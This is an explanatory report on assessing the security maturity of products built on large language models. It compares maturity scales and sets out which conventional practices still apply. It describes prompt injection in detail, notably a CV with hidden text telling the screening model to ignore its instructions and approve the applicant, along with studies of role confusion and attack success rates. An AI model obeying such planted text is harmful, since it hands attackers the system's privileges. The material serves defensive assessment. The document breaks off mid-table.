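# Assessing the Security Maturity of Systems Built on Large Language Models

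## What a maturity model measures and how a language model reads its input

A security maturity model is a scale, usually of three to five levels, that describes how developed an organisation's security practices are, with criteria for each level. Organisations use these scales to find weak spots, and buyers use them to judge suppliers. The established maturity models are based on the assumption that software keeps its code separate from the data it processes and responds the same way each time it is given the same test. A large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT, processes instructions and documents as one stream of text, and its answer to the same question can change from one run to the next. Companies now build LLMs into products that read email, screen job applicants and operate other software. Anyone assessing the security maturity of such a product needs to know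 what the levels on these scales mean and how an LLM processes text.

### Where maturity levels come from

Maturity levels began in quality management. Philip Crosby's book *Quality is Free* (1979) described five stages in which companies adopt quality practices. Ron Radice and colleagues at IBM adapted the stages to software under the direction of Watts Humphrey, who took the idea to the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University in 1986. The US government had asked for a way to assess the firms that wrote its software, and Humphrey set out a five-level answer in *Characterizing the Software Process* (1987). The fuller version came from Paulk, Curtis and colleagues (1993), in *Capability Maturity Model for Software, Version 1.1*. For them a process is mature to the extent that it is "explicitly defined, managed, measured, controlled, and effective". Their levels are these:

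1. Initial: staff improvise, and success depends on individual effort.
2. Repeatable: managers track cost, schedule and functionality, so that a team can repeat an earlier success on a similar project.
3. Defined: the organisation documents a standard process, and every project works from an approved, tailored version of it.
4. Managed: the organisation takes detailed measurements of its process and products and uses them to control both.
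5. Optimizing: teams use those measurements to improve the process itself, for instance by tracing defects to their causes so that the same kind does not return.

The scale is ordinal, so Level 4 ranks above Level 2 but can't be called twice as mature. To reach a level, an organisation must meet every goal in that level's "key process areas", which are clusters of related activities such as requirements management (Level 2) or peer review (Level 3).

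Paulk and colleagues use ten projects of the same size, all due on 1 May, to illustrate what a level predicts. In a Level 1 organisation the delivery dates scatter widely, and many fall well after the target. In a Level 5 organisation they cluster close to it. A level therefore describes the spread of results across many projects. They call the range of results to expect from a process its capability, and the results a project actually achieves its performance. A single project can fall well short of its organisation's capability. One cause they give is a radical change of technology, which staff need time to learn. A company's first product built on a language model fits that description fairly well.

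They acknowledged other limits too. Their model "does not guarantee" a successful product. They had so few real examples of Levels 4 and 5 that they defined those levels partly by analogy with other industries. Users of the early framework had too often mistaken its questionnaire for the model itself, which is still an easy mistake to make. The idea spread despite these limits, and according to the CMMI Institute, organisations in any industry can now use the successor models, known as CMMI.

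### One security practice at three levels

The Software Assurance Maturity Model (SAMM) applies the same idea to software security. Volunteers maintain it at the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation. SAMM divides the work into five business functions: governance, design, implementation, verification and operations. Each function contains three security practices, and each practice has two streams of activity that run through three maturity levels. Activities at the lower levels are easier to carry out and less formal, according to OWASP's *Quick start guide for version 2.0*. An organisation sets its own target level for each practice, which need not be Level 3.

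Security testing, one of the verification practices, is an example of how the maturity levels build on one another. OWASP's *Security Testing* divides the practice into two streams, one of automated tests that scale easily to many applications and one of slower expert work.

| Level | Automated testing | Expert testing | Assessor's question about automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Teams use automated security testing tools | Testers examine high-risk components by hand | Do tools scan your applications? |
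| 2 | Teams tune the tools to each application | Testers carry out manual penetration tests, which are authorised attempts to break in | Do you customise the tools to your applications and technology? |
| 3 | Scans run within the build and deployment process | Security testing becomes part of development | Do you integrate the scans into build and deployment? |

The organisation answers each question about automation with one of four options, which OWASP words as no, some, at least half, and most or all. The answers depend on quality criteria. At Level 3, for example, managers must follow the test results during development, and the results must feed into defect handling.

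These answers measure coverage. Suppose a company runs forty applications and scans all of them on every build, which earns it the top answer. One of them uses a language model to read CVs and rank applicants. The scanners inspect that application's source code, send test inputs to its web forms, and find nothing wrong. The company's answer is true, but it doesn't show whether a sentence inside a CV can change the ranking, because nobody has checked.

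Low maturity does not imply an insecure system either. A two-person firm with almost no security programme might sell a summariser that can only print text on its user's own screen, where an attacker has little to gain. Maturity is a property of the programme, while a system's security depends on what an attacker can make that particular system do. A mature programme makes a secure system more likely but does not guarantee one.

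SAMM's maintainers accept part of this point. OWASP acknowledges that the model does not mention AI, though practices such as threat modelling and incident response still apply to AI systems. Assessors must look elsewhere for AI-specific controls, and other groups have written maturity models for AI itself. OWASP's *Navigating the AI Frontier* (2026) gives prompt injection, which the CV example below illustrates, as a key case that needs dedicated controls. The maintainers plan to add guidance and adjust SAMM's wording rather than rebuild its structure. They also warn of "maturity inflation", in which an earlier score may no longer describe a company's code once code generators have multiplied the amount of software it produces.

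### Tokens, the context window and sampling

The way a language model reads text helps explain how a sentence in a CV could change a ranking. A program called a tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with a number. The model receives only these numbers, in order. Its context window is the whole sequence it reads before it produces the next token.

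From that sequence the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the "temperature", a setting the developer can usually choose. The system then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, a step called sampling. It adds the token to the end of the sequence and runs the model again, repeating this process until the model produces a token that marks the end of the answer.

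Suppose a CV-screening system has only two plausible next tokens, "advance" with a score of 2 and "reject" with a score of 0. At a temperature of 1, the model samples "advance" 88% of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises this to 98%, and raising it to 2 lowers it to 73%. The same CV can therefore receive different verdicts on different days, even if the system has not changed. An early difference also tends to grow, because each sampled token becomes part of the input for the next one. A temperature near zero removes most of the variation, but small numerical differences in the hardware's calculations can still change which token is chosen when the scores are close.

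A model fresh from pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict the next token in a vast body of text, continues whatever it receives rather than following instructions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example using a prompt that breaks off just before the name of the US president in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model at this stage, supplied George W. Bush, went on to the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona, and then produced what reads like scraps of web pages. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answered the same prompt in two sentences and stopped. Developers teach a model to follow requests by training it on examples of requests and good responses, but it still works by predicting the next token.

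### How separate messages become one sequence

A chat application displays and stores its messages separately, each with a role. The system role holds the developer's standing instructions, the user role holds what the person types, and the assistant role holds the model's replies. Before the messages reach the model, a short piece of code called a chat template joins them together.

Lambert illustrates one such template with a system message asking for answers in the style of a pirate and a user message asking how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. The template puts the messages into "a single flat token sequence", giving each one a start marker, the name of the role, the text, and an end marker. It then adds the opening of an assistant message and leaves the rest blank, so that the most likely continuation is a reply.

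Documents and tool results reach the model the same way. *JoyInside-VLM-Agent* (2026) describes an agent, a system whose model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. Its template places tool results inside user messages, between tags that record where they came from, so text from outside shares a message type with the user's own words. *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a different division. The developers considered putting a task's instructions in a higher-level role and the material to be worked on in the user role, but chose to treat the instructions as user input and the material as context.

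The role markers are themselves tokens and have no built-in authority over the text that follows them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes them as reserved vocabulary entries that a model learns to parse as delimiters. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) documents that different model families write the same role with entirely different token sequences. Each family's training template sets the sequence it uses.

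An exercise in Lambert's book shows a model learning to follow a chat template. The reader trains a small base model on conversations in the template and prints its responses to fixed prompts every 50 steps. At first the model rambles, repeats the prompt and produces malformed role markers. After a few hundred steps it answers the same prompts concisely and stops. Ordinary code can enforce only the distinction between real and imitation markers, because a tokeniser can refuse to convert a typed imitation into the reserved token. How the model treats the text between real markers depends on training.

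That learned behaviour is unreliable. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped identical passages of web text in different role tags and trained simple classifiers to recognise the tag from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tags. The researchers then ran a conversation about gardening through gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. The classifier gave the model's reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning with the correct tags and 83% with no tags. When the researchers wrapped the entire conversation in user tags, the style of the reasoning outweighed its label, and the classifier still gave it an 85% probability of being reasoning and only 2% of being user text.

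The conversation is a single case study, but Ye and colleagues found the same pattern in other models. The measure also predicted behaviour. Over 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier detected the least role confusion to 70% where it detected the most.

Training provides some protection. When Ye and colleagues hid a standard malicious command in a web page, all but one of the models they tested followed it in at most 2% of attempts. A new kind of attack they designed succeeded in 56 to 70% of attempts. They interpret such gaps as evidence that models recognise familiar attacks instead of tracking where text came from. If they are right, a good result against known attacks is weak evidence that a model will resist new ones.

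### A CV with hidden text

David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes the applicant-screening case in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the Centre published on 8 December 2025. A recruiter's system instructs a language model to score whether a CV meets the job's requirements, then gives it each candidate's CV to score. One candidate has added hidden text that tells the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application.

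The candidate might, for instance, write the hidden sentence in white letters on a white background. A recruiter who opens the file sees an ordinary CV, but the software that extracts the text ignores colour and includes the hidden sentence. The template then joins the recruiter's instruction and the full text of the CV into one sequence, and the model computes its next token from all of it. If the hidden sentence makes approval likely enough, the candidate gets the interview, perhaps on every run or perhaps on one in five. A scanner that looks for coding errors finds none, because every component did what its developers built it to do.

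Prompt injection is an attack in which text supplied to a model changes its behaviour against the developer's intent. David C's definition focuses on the developer, who combines trusted instructions with untrusted content and then treats the output as if a robust boundary had separated them. The term dates from 2022.

The CV attack is indirect because the text arrives in content the system processes, and the candidate never needs access to the system. It would be direct if the candidate typed the same text into a chatbot on the recruiter's website. Ye and colleagues similarly divide attacks by whether they enter through the user's channel or a tool's output. They add that "jailbreaking", or persuading a chatbot to ignore its content policy, is a broader category that only partly overlaps with prompt injection.

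For an assessor, direct and indirect attacks differ mostly in who can carry them out and whose permissions they use. A direct attacker needs an account or a chat window, and the operator can restrict what that account may do. An indirect attacker only has to write something that the system will read later, while it is running for someone else with that person's permissions.

Prompt injection ranks first among the leading security risks for LLM applications listed by OWASP (2026), for the third year running. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports relatively few recorded incidents, however. The ranking is best read as practitioners' judgement about where these systems are weak, rather than a count of the damage so far.

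### The inherently confusable deputy

David C explains the attack by comparing a language model with a database. A database can keep the commands in a query separate from the values that a visitor typed, but inside a language model "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can train a model to prioritize instructions, mark the data as data, or try to detect attacks. David C sees all of these as attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that does not have one.

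David C therefore proposes to treat the model as a "confused deputy", the computer security term for a program that someone tricks into using privileges they lack themselves. Here, the candidate has no authority to approve applicants, so they get the screening system to use its own. In conventional software, a programmer can repair such a flaw, for example by making the program check who authorized each request. A language model has no dependable place for that check, because the request reaches it as more text in the same sequence, which is why he calls it an "inherently confusable deputy".

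This argument shows that current models enforce no boundary between instructions and data, and the experiments on role tags support this conclusion. It does not show that the problem is permanent. A system that predicts tokens could in principle learn to give retrieved text no authority, and a future design might carry the source of each token separately. David C is similarly cautious, writing that such attacks "may never be totally mitigated". But nobody can yet demonstrate that a given model has learned to distinguish instructions from data for every input an attacker might write, so an assessment cannot treat a model's good behaviour as a guarantee.

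The focus then shifts to how likely an attack is to succeed and how much harm it can do. When a model can call tools, David C defines the worst case as whatever an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. If the screening system only shows a score to a recruiter who reads every CV anyway, the hidden text can at most get an applicant an undeserved interview. If a system with the same model and template also has permission to search other applicants' files and send email, a hidden sentence could expose all of those files.

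Some risk remains after every such measure. Security staff call this residual risk, and a named person has to accept or refuse it. If the organisation cannot tolerate that risk, David C advises that the task may not be a good use for a language model.

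## Deciding which conventional security practices still hold

OWASP says SAMM supplies "the skeleton of the program" for organisations that build AI systems. Practices such as compliance management cover newer risks only at a high level. These risks include data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with a model's training data.

A language model needs the security testing and controlled build named in OWASP's SAMM as much as any other software does. SAMM's quality criteria for these practices are harder to apply. To earn credit for testing security requirements, a team must record each result "as a pass or fail condition", and its build process must "produce the same result" each time. Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) observe in *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* that earlier surveys of web security also generally assumed deterministic processing, in which the same input gives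 the same output, and clear trust boundaries. A system built on a language model may have neither, so an assessor has to check what each practice assumes before giving credit for it.

### SQL injection, step by step

Programs query most databases in a language called SQL. GitHub's *Thinking beyond SQL injection* (2022) gives the example of a query that looks up a customer's account balance. Suppose a careless developer builds that query by joining fixed text to whatever name a visitor types.

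1. A visitor types `alice`. The program sends `SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = 'alice'`, and the database returns Alice's balance.
2. An attacker types `x' OR '1'='1` in the same box. The program joins the text as before and sends `SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = 'x' OR '1'='1'`.
3. The database parses this string to work out its structure. The attacker's first quotation mark closes the name early, so the parser treats `OR` as part of the command.
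4. Since `'1'='1'` is true for every row, the database returns every customer's balance.

With a parameterised query, the program first sends `SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = ?`, and the database parses it and fixes its structure. The program supplies the name only after this parsing, so the database treats an attacker's `x' OR '1'='1` as a literal name, finds no matching customer and returns nothing. According to OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, a database used this way will "always distinguish between code and data", whatever the user types.

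That guarantee covers attacks nobody has thought of yet, and a reviewer can confirm it by reading a few lines of code. But it does not establish that the visitor has any right to see Alice's balance, and GitHub notes that developers cannot parameterise every part of a query. OWASP strongly discourages relying on the older alternative, escaping, in which the program rewrites dangerous characters so that the parser treats them as ordinary text.

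A prompt template can look like a parameterised query, but it works much like the careless program that joined its text in step 2. The recruiter's developer writes "Score this CV against the job requirements", followed by a slot for the CV, and ordinary code fills the slot before the model runs. No earlier stage fixes the meaning of the recruiter's instruction so that the CV can be treated purely as a value. Putting the CV between tags may make an attack less likely to work, but this is closer to escaping than to parameterising. It is also weaker than escaping in SQL, where the grammar defines which characters are dangerous, because English has no equivalent rules.

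The same product still needs parameterised queries elsewhere. If the model extracts a candidate's name and ordinary code looks it up, the code should pass the name as a parameter, since an attacker may have chosen it. Parameterising does much less when the model writes the whole query, because the model's output is then the command itself. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes a data-analysis agent that writes `WHERE status = 'active'` on one run and `WHERE status IN ('active', 'pending')` on another. Both are valid SQL, but they return different records. The main protection left is to limit what the database account can read or change.

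Input validation has a related problem. The Center for Internet Security, a non-profit that publishes a widely used control catalogue, recommends in safeguard 16.10 that applications check all input for size, data type, and acceptable ranges or formats. This assumes that harmful input differs in form from acceptable input. That works for a date of birth, but in a CV, the sentence "this candidate meets every requirement" has the same form whether a former manager wrote it in good faith or an applicant planted it to influence the model. A filter can't list the bad phrases either because, as David C points out, an attacker has endless ways to reword them.

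An assessor can still give a system credit for validating file types and sizes. Validating the model's output is also useful. Checking that the score is a whole number from 0 to 100 keeps malformed answers out of the next program, although it will let through an undeserved 95.

### Four causes of varying results

Conventional tests rely on repeated runs giving the same result. With language models, results can differ between runs for four separate reasons, which need different remedies.

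**Random sampling** means drawing each next token from the model's probabilities. Software does this with a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that produces the same series of numbers whenever it starts from the same seed. Hydari and Iqbal show that two copies of a model with the same weights (the numbers it learned in training), context and generator state will choose the same token at every step if they also compute identical scores. Copies running on a commercial service may well compute different scores.

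**Batching** is one reason the same prompt can produce different outputs. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, gives a simple example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server usually processes many customers' requests together, and the size of that batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Other customers' traffic can therefore change the last digits of a model's scores, which is enough to swap the ranking of two tokens that are almost tied.

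The company asked a large open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the researchers substituted routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses matched. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the best version of these routines took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the standard software. Serving software has begun to adopt such routines, according to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026). An organisation that runs its own model can choose these slower routines, but a customer of a hosted service generally can't.

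**Silent updates** occur when a provider changes a model, or the software around it, without telling customers. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) includes changes to safety classifiers, system prompts and the routing of requests between models. Customers can miss published changes too. DeepSeek used the name `deepseek-chat` for ten documented releases in nineteen months, so a customer's code could stay the same while the model behind it changed. Of the nine providers Abraham and Bucknall examined, five document model names that customers can use to stay on a fixed version. They found no provider that lets outsiders confirm that the model it serves is the one it evaluated.

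Direct measurements suggest that hosted models do change. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" to 189 hosted endpoints (the addresses at which programs call models) every hour for more than four months and compared the probabilities of the first token in the reply. They detected likely changes at rates of 2.2 and 0.8 per endpoint per year at the hosting companies Fireworks and Chutes, respectively. Their test does not distinguish a new model from new hardware, so some of these changes may not have mattered to customers.

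**Sensitivity to wording** would remain even if an operator eliminated the other three. A tester of conventional software can try one input from each class because the same branch of code handles the whole class. If a form rejects one 300-character password for its length, it will reject the others. A language model has no such branch for "CVs that contain an instruction". It computes new scores for each rewording, so passing a test with one wording is limited evidence that it will pass with similar wordings.

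### What temperature zero does and does not fix

Setting the temperature to zero makes the software pick the highest-scoring token instead of drawing one at random, but it leaves the other three causes in place. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) points out that test suites still tend to rely on this setting for reproducibility.

Testing at temperature zero can also give a misleading picture of an attack. Suppose a hidden sentence in a CV leaves the token "advance" with a score just 0.1 below "reject", and no other token is plausible. At temperature zero, the system rejects the candidate every time, unless small numerical differences reverse the order of the two scores, and the tester records a failed attack. At a temperature of 1, the same CV succeeds 48% of the time. If the candidate then changes a word and this happens to raise the score of "advance" by 0.2, the success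 rate rises to only 52% at a temperature of 1, but it goes from 0% to 100% at temperature zero. An applicant who can try different wordings will look for one that makes "advance" score higher than "reject".

Hydari and Iqbal advise that temperature zero "should be read narrowly". An agent's behaviour can also vary because of live databases, web pages and tool failures, none of which depend on how the model picks tokens. They do recommend deterministic runs for diagnosis. With the sampling fixed, a tester can more easily see whether an edited prompt or a new tool definition caused a change in behaviour. This use is sensible, but an assessor should not treat an attack's failure at temperature zero as evidence that it will fail in production.

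### Practices that need a new form

Closing the ticket on a flaw assumes that somebody can find the cause and remove it. OWASP rewards teams that rate each defect, set a deadline for the fix and report how often they meet it. This process suits some flaws in LLM products. In *A New Era in LLM Security*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that files uploaded to OpenAI's GPT-4 system in one session were accessible from another. Developers can repair a fault like that and close the ticket. The researchers also found that OpenAI had tried to stop the model from producing links to external images, which an attacker could use to carry data out of a conversation. The model refused direct requests, but two other strategies got round the restriction. Wu and colleagues concluded that an analyst must examine both whether such a constraint exists and how robust it is.

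The image-link flaw would be hard to fix, but a developer could easily close its ticket by adding a line to the system prompt that stops the reported attack. The deadline statistics would improve, though a reworded attack may still succeed. SAMM already contains a better approach. Where a fix is not feasible in time, OWASP expects the people responsible to understand the risk and, where suitable, to add compensating controls, which limit the harm by other means. A prompt injection weakness should be handled this way, with a named owner, and should not be marked as fixed. An assessor who finds dozens of closed prompt injection tickets should ask what change was made to close them.

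Regression testing needs a similar change. At the highest level of SAMM's requirements-driven testing, OWASP expects an automated test for every bug the team has found and fixed, so that the bug cannot return unnoticed. But if an attack works on one run in twenty, a system that is still vulnerable will pass a single-run test nineteen times out of twenty. The team has to repeat the test, using statistics to choose the number of runs, and compare the attack's success rate with a limit set beforehand. The result is still a pass or a fail, so the SAMM criterion still applies.

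*RADE* (2026) recommends running each update on a persistent set of requests and on a fresh set, and then measuring how often the system's decision changes:

D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)]

Here g_t(x) is the kind of outcome that version t produces for request x, such as answering, abstaining or authorising an action. If 6 of 200 test CVs move from "reject" to "advance" after an update, D is 3%, and somebody should read those six. A change may be an improvement, so a nonzero D is not necessarily a failure. D also misses changes to an answer's content that leave its category the same. When sampling is on, the old version's outcomes will vary from run to run, so the team needs to measure that variation before attributing any change to the update.

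Code review assumes that a person can work out what a program will do by reading it. Nobody can do this with a model's weights, which are billions of numbers with no line that handles a particular task, but people can still review the code around the model. OWASP SAMM directs manual review towards high-risk components such as access control and data parsers. In an LLM product, these should also include the code that assembles the context, the tool definitions and the parser that turns the model's output into an action. Hydari and Iqbal describe a customer-support agent that, given the same refund complaint, might look up the order on one run and escalate the case on another. Even without knowing which it will do, a reviewer can determine whether the agent is able to issue a refund at all.

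System prompts need review because reviewers can mistake their instructions for access rules. "Never reveal another applicant's details", for example, is only more text in the model's input sequence and does not count as a permission check.

Change control assumes that an organisation decides when its components change and can tell when they have. OWASP recommends builds that are reproducible byte for byte where possible, and teams check what they deploy against signatures from the build. Conventional software libraries fit this scheme because a team chooses when to adopt a new version. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) contrasts them with hosted models, which can change while their address stays the same, and proposes automated gates that block an update until it passes defined tests. Such a gate only works if the customer chooses when to adopt an update, so the customer needs a pinned version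 and some reason to trust that it will not change.

Without one, the tests have to run continuously. *AI Assurance* (2026) gives the example of a travel assistant instructed to recommend non-stop flights first. After an unannounced update, it occasionally ignores that instruction, but no error appears, and weeks pass before anyone identifies the pattern. SAMM also leaves room for this kind of testing, because OWASP calls for compensating measures where a team cannot check signatures, as with externally built software. Better evidence is technically possible. The hosting service Replicate labels each deployment with a hash, a fingerprint computed from its contents. Abraham and Bucknall found no equivalent at any other provider or host in their sample.

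The customer's own prompts also belong under change control. Chauvin and colleagues describe three incidents in 2025 in which a modified system prompt reached users of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. At the time, two were attributed to rogue employees and the third to a bad update. A prompt is easy to edit and looks like harmless configuration, which is a good reason to require a second person to approve changes.

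### Practices that carry over

Least privilege means giving each component only the permissions it needs. It assumes that any component might fail or fall under an attacker's control, which is a reasonable assumption about a language model. David C relays a simple version from a discussion between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, which is that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. While reading a CV, the screening system would have no more access than the applicant. Code outside the model must enforce this restriction.

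Organisations keep an inventory because they can't protect what they don't know they run. Teams following OWASP SAMM's *Secure Build* identify their software dependencies and track the security status of each. For an LLM product, the inventory also includes the model and its exact version, the system prompt, the document sources and the tools. Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues (2026), in *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems*, discuss a formal version called an AI bill of materials. They warn that attackers can forge these records, and that too much detail in them can help someone plan an attack.

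Logging is useful only if an investigator can reconstruct an incident from the records. A log of final scores alone would not reveal that hidden text produced one of them. David C suggests that operators may need to keep the model's full input and output as well as its tool calls. Attackers usually have to refine an attack, so a run of failed tool calls may give early warning of one. Hydari and Iqbal would also log retries, the results of validation checks and the action that the parser extracted. The recruiter's logs will now contain entire CVs, so they need their own access controls.

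| Practice | Assumption behind it | Verdict for a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Input validation | Harmful input differs in form from acceptable input | Fails for free text; still works for file types, sizes and structured output |
| Parameterised queries | The interpreter receives commands and values separately | No equivalent inside a prompt; still necessary where ordinary code queries a database |
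| Fixing a flaw and closing the ticket | Somebody can find the cause and remove it | New form: record prompt injection as a residual risk with an owner and compensating controls |
| Pass-or-fail regression tests | The same test gives the same result | New form: repeat each test and compare the rate with a limit |
| Code review | A reader can predict behaviour from the code | Fails for the weights; extends to prompt assembly, tools and output parsing |
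| Change control | The organisation decides when components change | New form: pin versions, control prompts and retest hosted models on a schedule |
| Least privilege | Any component may fail or come under an attacker's control | Carries over, and matters more |
| Inventory | An organisation must know what it runs | Carries over, with more items |
| Logging | Investigators can reconstruct events from records | Carries over, with fuller records |

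### The objection from conventional software

A sceptical engineer might reply that none of this is new. Conventional software has confused code with data for decades. David C lists SQL injection; cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's script runs in another visitor's browser; and buffer overflows, in which overlong input spills into memory and can run as code. Conventional software can also vary between runs. If several processor cores add to one running total, the order of the additions depends on which core finishes first, and Thinking Machines notes that the rounding can therefore differ between runs.

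The engineer is right that conventional practices never delivered certainty. According to David C, SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites relied on SQL and few had dealt with the risk. Better defaults made the flaw rare, but only after about a decade of breaches. A supplier's high maturity level would have given customers little reassurance if it still built SQL queries by joining strings together.

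The comparison does not extend to the remedies. The websites of 2010 were vulnerable because their developers had not used the separation between instructions and data that databases could already enforce. Engineers can also handle much of the variation in conventional software, either by fixing the order of operations or by stating a property that must hold in every order. Fixing the order of operations in a language model makes its answers repeatable but does not separate instructions from data. If the Feynman prompt had contained a successful injection, the researchers' improved routines would have reproduced the attack 1,000 times.

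### The objection from deceived staff

People also confuse instructions with data. A recruiter may believe a forged reference, and an accounts clerk may pay a fake invoice because an email claims to come from the chief executive. Many companies test for this by sending staff simulated phishing emails. They track the share who click and try to reduce it, without expecting it to reach zero. If a security programme can assess staff by their failure rate, there seems to be little reason not to assess a model the same way.

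This argument refutes the view that only pass-or-fail evidence belongs in a maturity assessment. It also points to the right kind of design, since a sensible company requires a second approval for large payments so that one deceived clerk can do only limited damage.

However, a click rate and an attack success rate are less alike than they look. Staff differ, so an email that fools one recruiter may reach a colleague who finds it odd and reports it, which protects everyone else. Copies of the same model share the same weaknesses, and a model with fixed weights does not learn from an attack unless its developers change something. People can also check a claim another way, for example by calling the chief executive on a known number. A model can do this only if a developer has given it the means, and an attacker's text may stop it from checking.

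Attackers can also rehearse against a model more easily than against a person. Sending a thousand versions of an email to the same accounts clerk would attract attention, but anyone who can buy access to the model behind a product can try a thousand versions in private and then send the best one. If 2% of attacks succeed in a test of 100 wordings, each wording might work occasionally, or two might work every time and the other 98 never. A patient attacker would find those two. A batch of typical emails may be enough for a phishing programme, but an attack success rate for a model means little until the assessor knows who wrote the attacks and how hard they tried to beat that particular system.

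## Choosing a maturity model and deciding what it will grade

An attack success rate describes one system, but a maturity level usually describes an organisation, so an assessor has to decide early what the final grade will apply to. The AI maturity models that have appeared since 2025 have very similar names but grade different things.

OWASP released its AI Maturity Assessment (AIMA), derived from SAMM, in August 2025. In May 2026 the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, and the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, each released an "AI Security Maturity Model", eight days apart. OWASP released an Enterprise Adoption Maturity Model for agents on 3 June. Cycode's *5 AI Security Maturity Models Compared (2026)* (2026) adds a fifth model, from Accenture and the Software Engineering Institute, where Humphrey developed the original levels. That model covers AI adoption in general, with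 risk and governance as one of eight dimensions, so it is less useful to a security assessor.

### Programme, practice or agent

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)* (2026) has the most explicit scope of the four. It grades the security programme of a whole enterprise and is "not a measurement of how mature any single AI project is". The programme has twelve categories in three domains:

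- **Foundational:** governance, organisation management (the technical enforcement of governance decisions), identity and access management, and security monitoring.
- **Structural:** infrastructure, model security, application security and data security.
- **Procedural:** risk and provider assessment, AI-supported development and the supply chain, privacy and compliance, and incident response.

The Alliance assumes that the organisation already runs a general security programme, so an AISMM level does not cover ordinary matters such as laptop security and staff vetting. It also does not cover how well the security team uses AI in its own work.

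SANS Institute's *How mature is your AI security posture?* (2026) has fifteen questions, five for each of three pillars. Protect covers the defence of AI systems, Govern covers policy and oversight, and Utilize includes whether analysts use AI to sort alerts and hunt for intruders. *SANS AI Security Maturity Model™ eBook* (Cochran, 2026) gives Utilize 30% of the default weighting. A recruitment company could therefore raise its SANS score by using AI to sort alerts, without changing the system that reads CVs. Anyone assessing a product built on a language model should report the Protect and Govern results separately from the total.

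AIMA keeps SAMM's five business functions as domains and adds three more: responsible AI principles, data management and privacy. SecurityCareers.help's *Building Trustworthy AI* explains that each domain has one stream of activity for creating and promoting a practice and another for measuring and improving it. The responsible AI domain includes fairness, bias and societal impact. These are worth assessing, but a company might score badly on them and well on security, or the reverse, so an average across all eight domains is of little use to a security team.

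AIMA grades practices within a scope the assessor defines, such as the whole organisation or one product group. SecurityCareers.help advises assessors to note where a central team outside that scope handles an activity, instead of answering "no". This advice matters for language models because product teams often share one contract with a model provider and one set of logs.

OWASP's Enterprise Adoption Maturity Model comes closest to grading a single system. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) describes two axes, one for the kind of agent an organisation is running and one for how well the organisation can govern it. The assessor places each agent workflow on both and checks whether they match. The magazine lists six kinds of deployment, which OWASP calls adoption tiers:

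- AT0: staff use AI tools that the organisation has not approved or does not know about.
- AT1: a vendor builds and fully controls the assistant.
- AT2: an AI platform works with the organisation's data but can't execute arbitrary code.
- AT3: someone configures an agent on a low-code platform, and it acts on real company data.
- AT4: an agent writes and runs code with local or cloud privileges.
- AT5: the organisation builds its own agent and controls its identity, tools and boundaries.

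Infosecurity Magazine gives this grid six tiers and four governance levels, numbered 0 to 3, while Cycode counts nine tiers and five levels. Cycode's count is probably right for the full grid. In the magazine's own introduction, the first axis extends to multi-agent and federated systems, which are missing from its list of tiers, and the second extends to "adaptive automated enforcement", which sounds like a step beyond its Level 3. An assessor should take the tiers from OWASP's *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01*, the report that contains the model, and write the version number next to the result.

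The tiers depend largely on who built the agent, so the same CV-screening agent could fall into several tiers. It would be AT1 if the recruiting firm switched on a feature in its personnel software, AT3 if an office manager assembled it on a low-code platform, and AT5 if the firm's engineers wrote it. A higher tier doesn't always mean more potential harm. An AT5 agent that can only look up job descriptions can do less harm than an AT3 agent that can email any applicant. A screener that only prints a score for a recruiter to read chooses no actions, so it is hardly an agent, and this maturity model is of little use for assessing it until it has tools.

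### The same number on four scales

If a supplier tells a customer, "We are at Level 3 for AI security," that could mean the highest level on AIMA or the middle level on the SANS and Cloud Security Alliance scales.

| Number | AIMA | SANS | Cloud Security Alliance | OWASP adoption model (governance axis) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No appreciable activity | Not a stage | Not a level | Unaware and ad hoc |
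| 1 | All Level 1 activities in place | Unaware, ad hoc | Initial: no AI-specific capabilities | Experimentation without guardrails |
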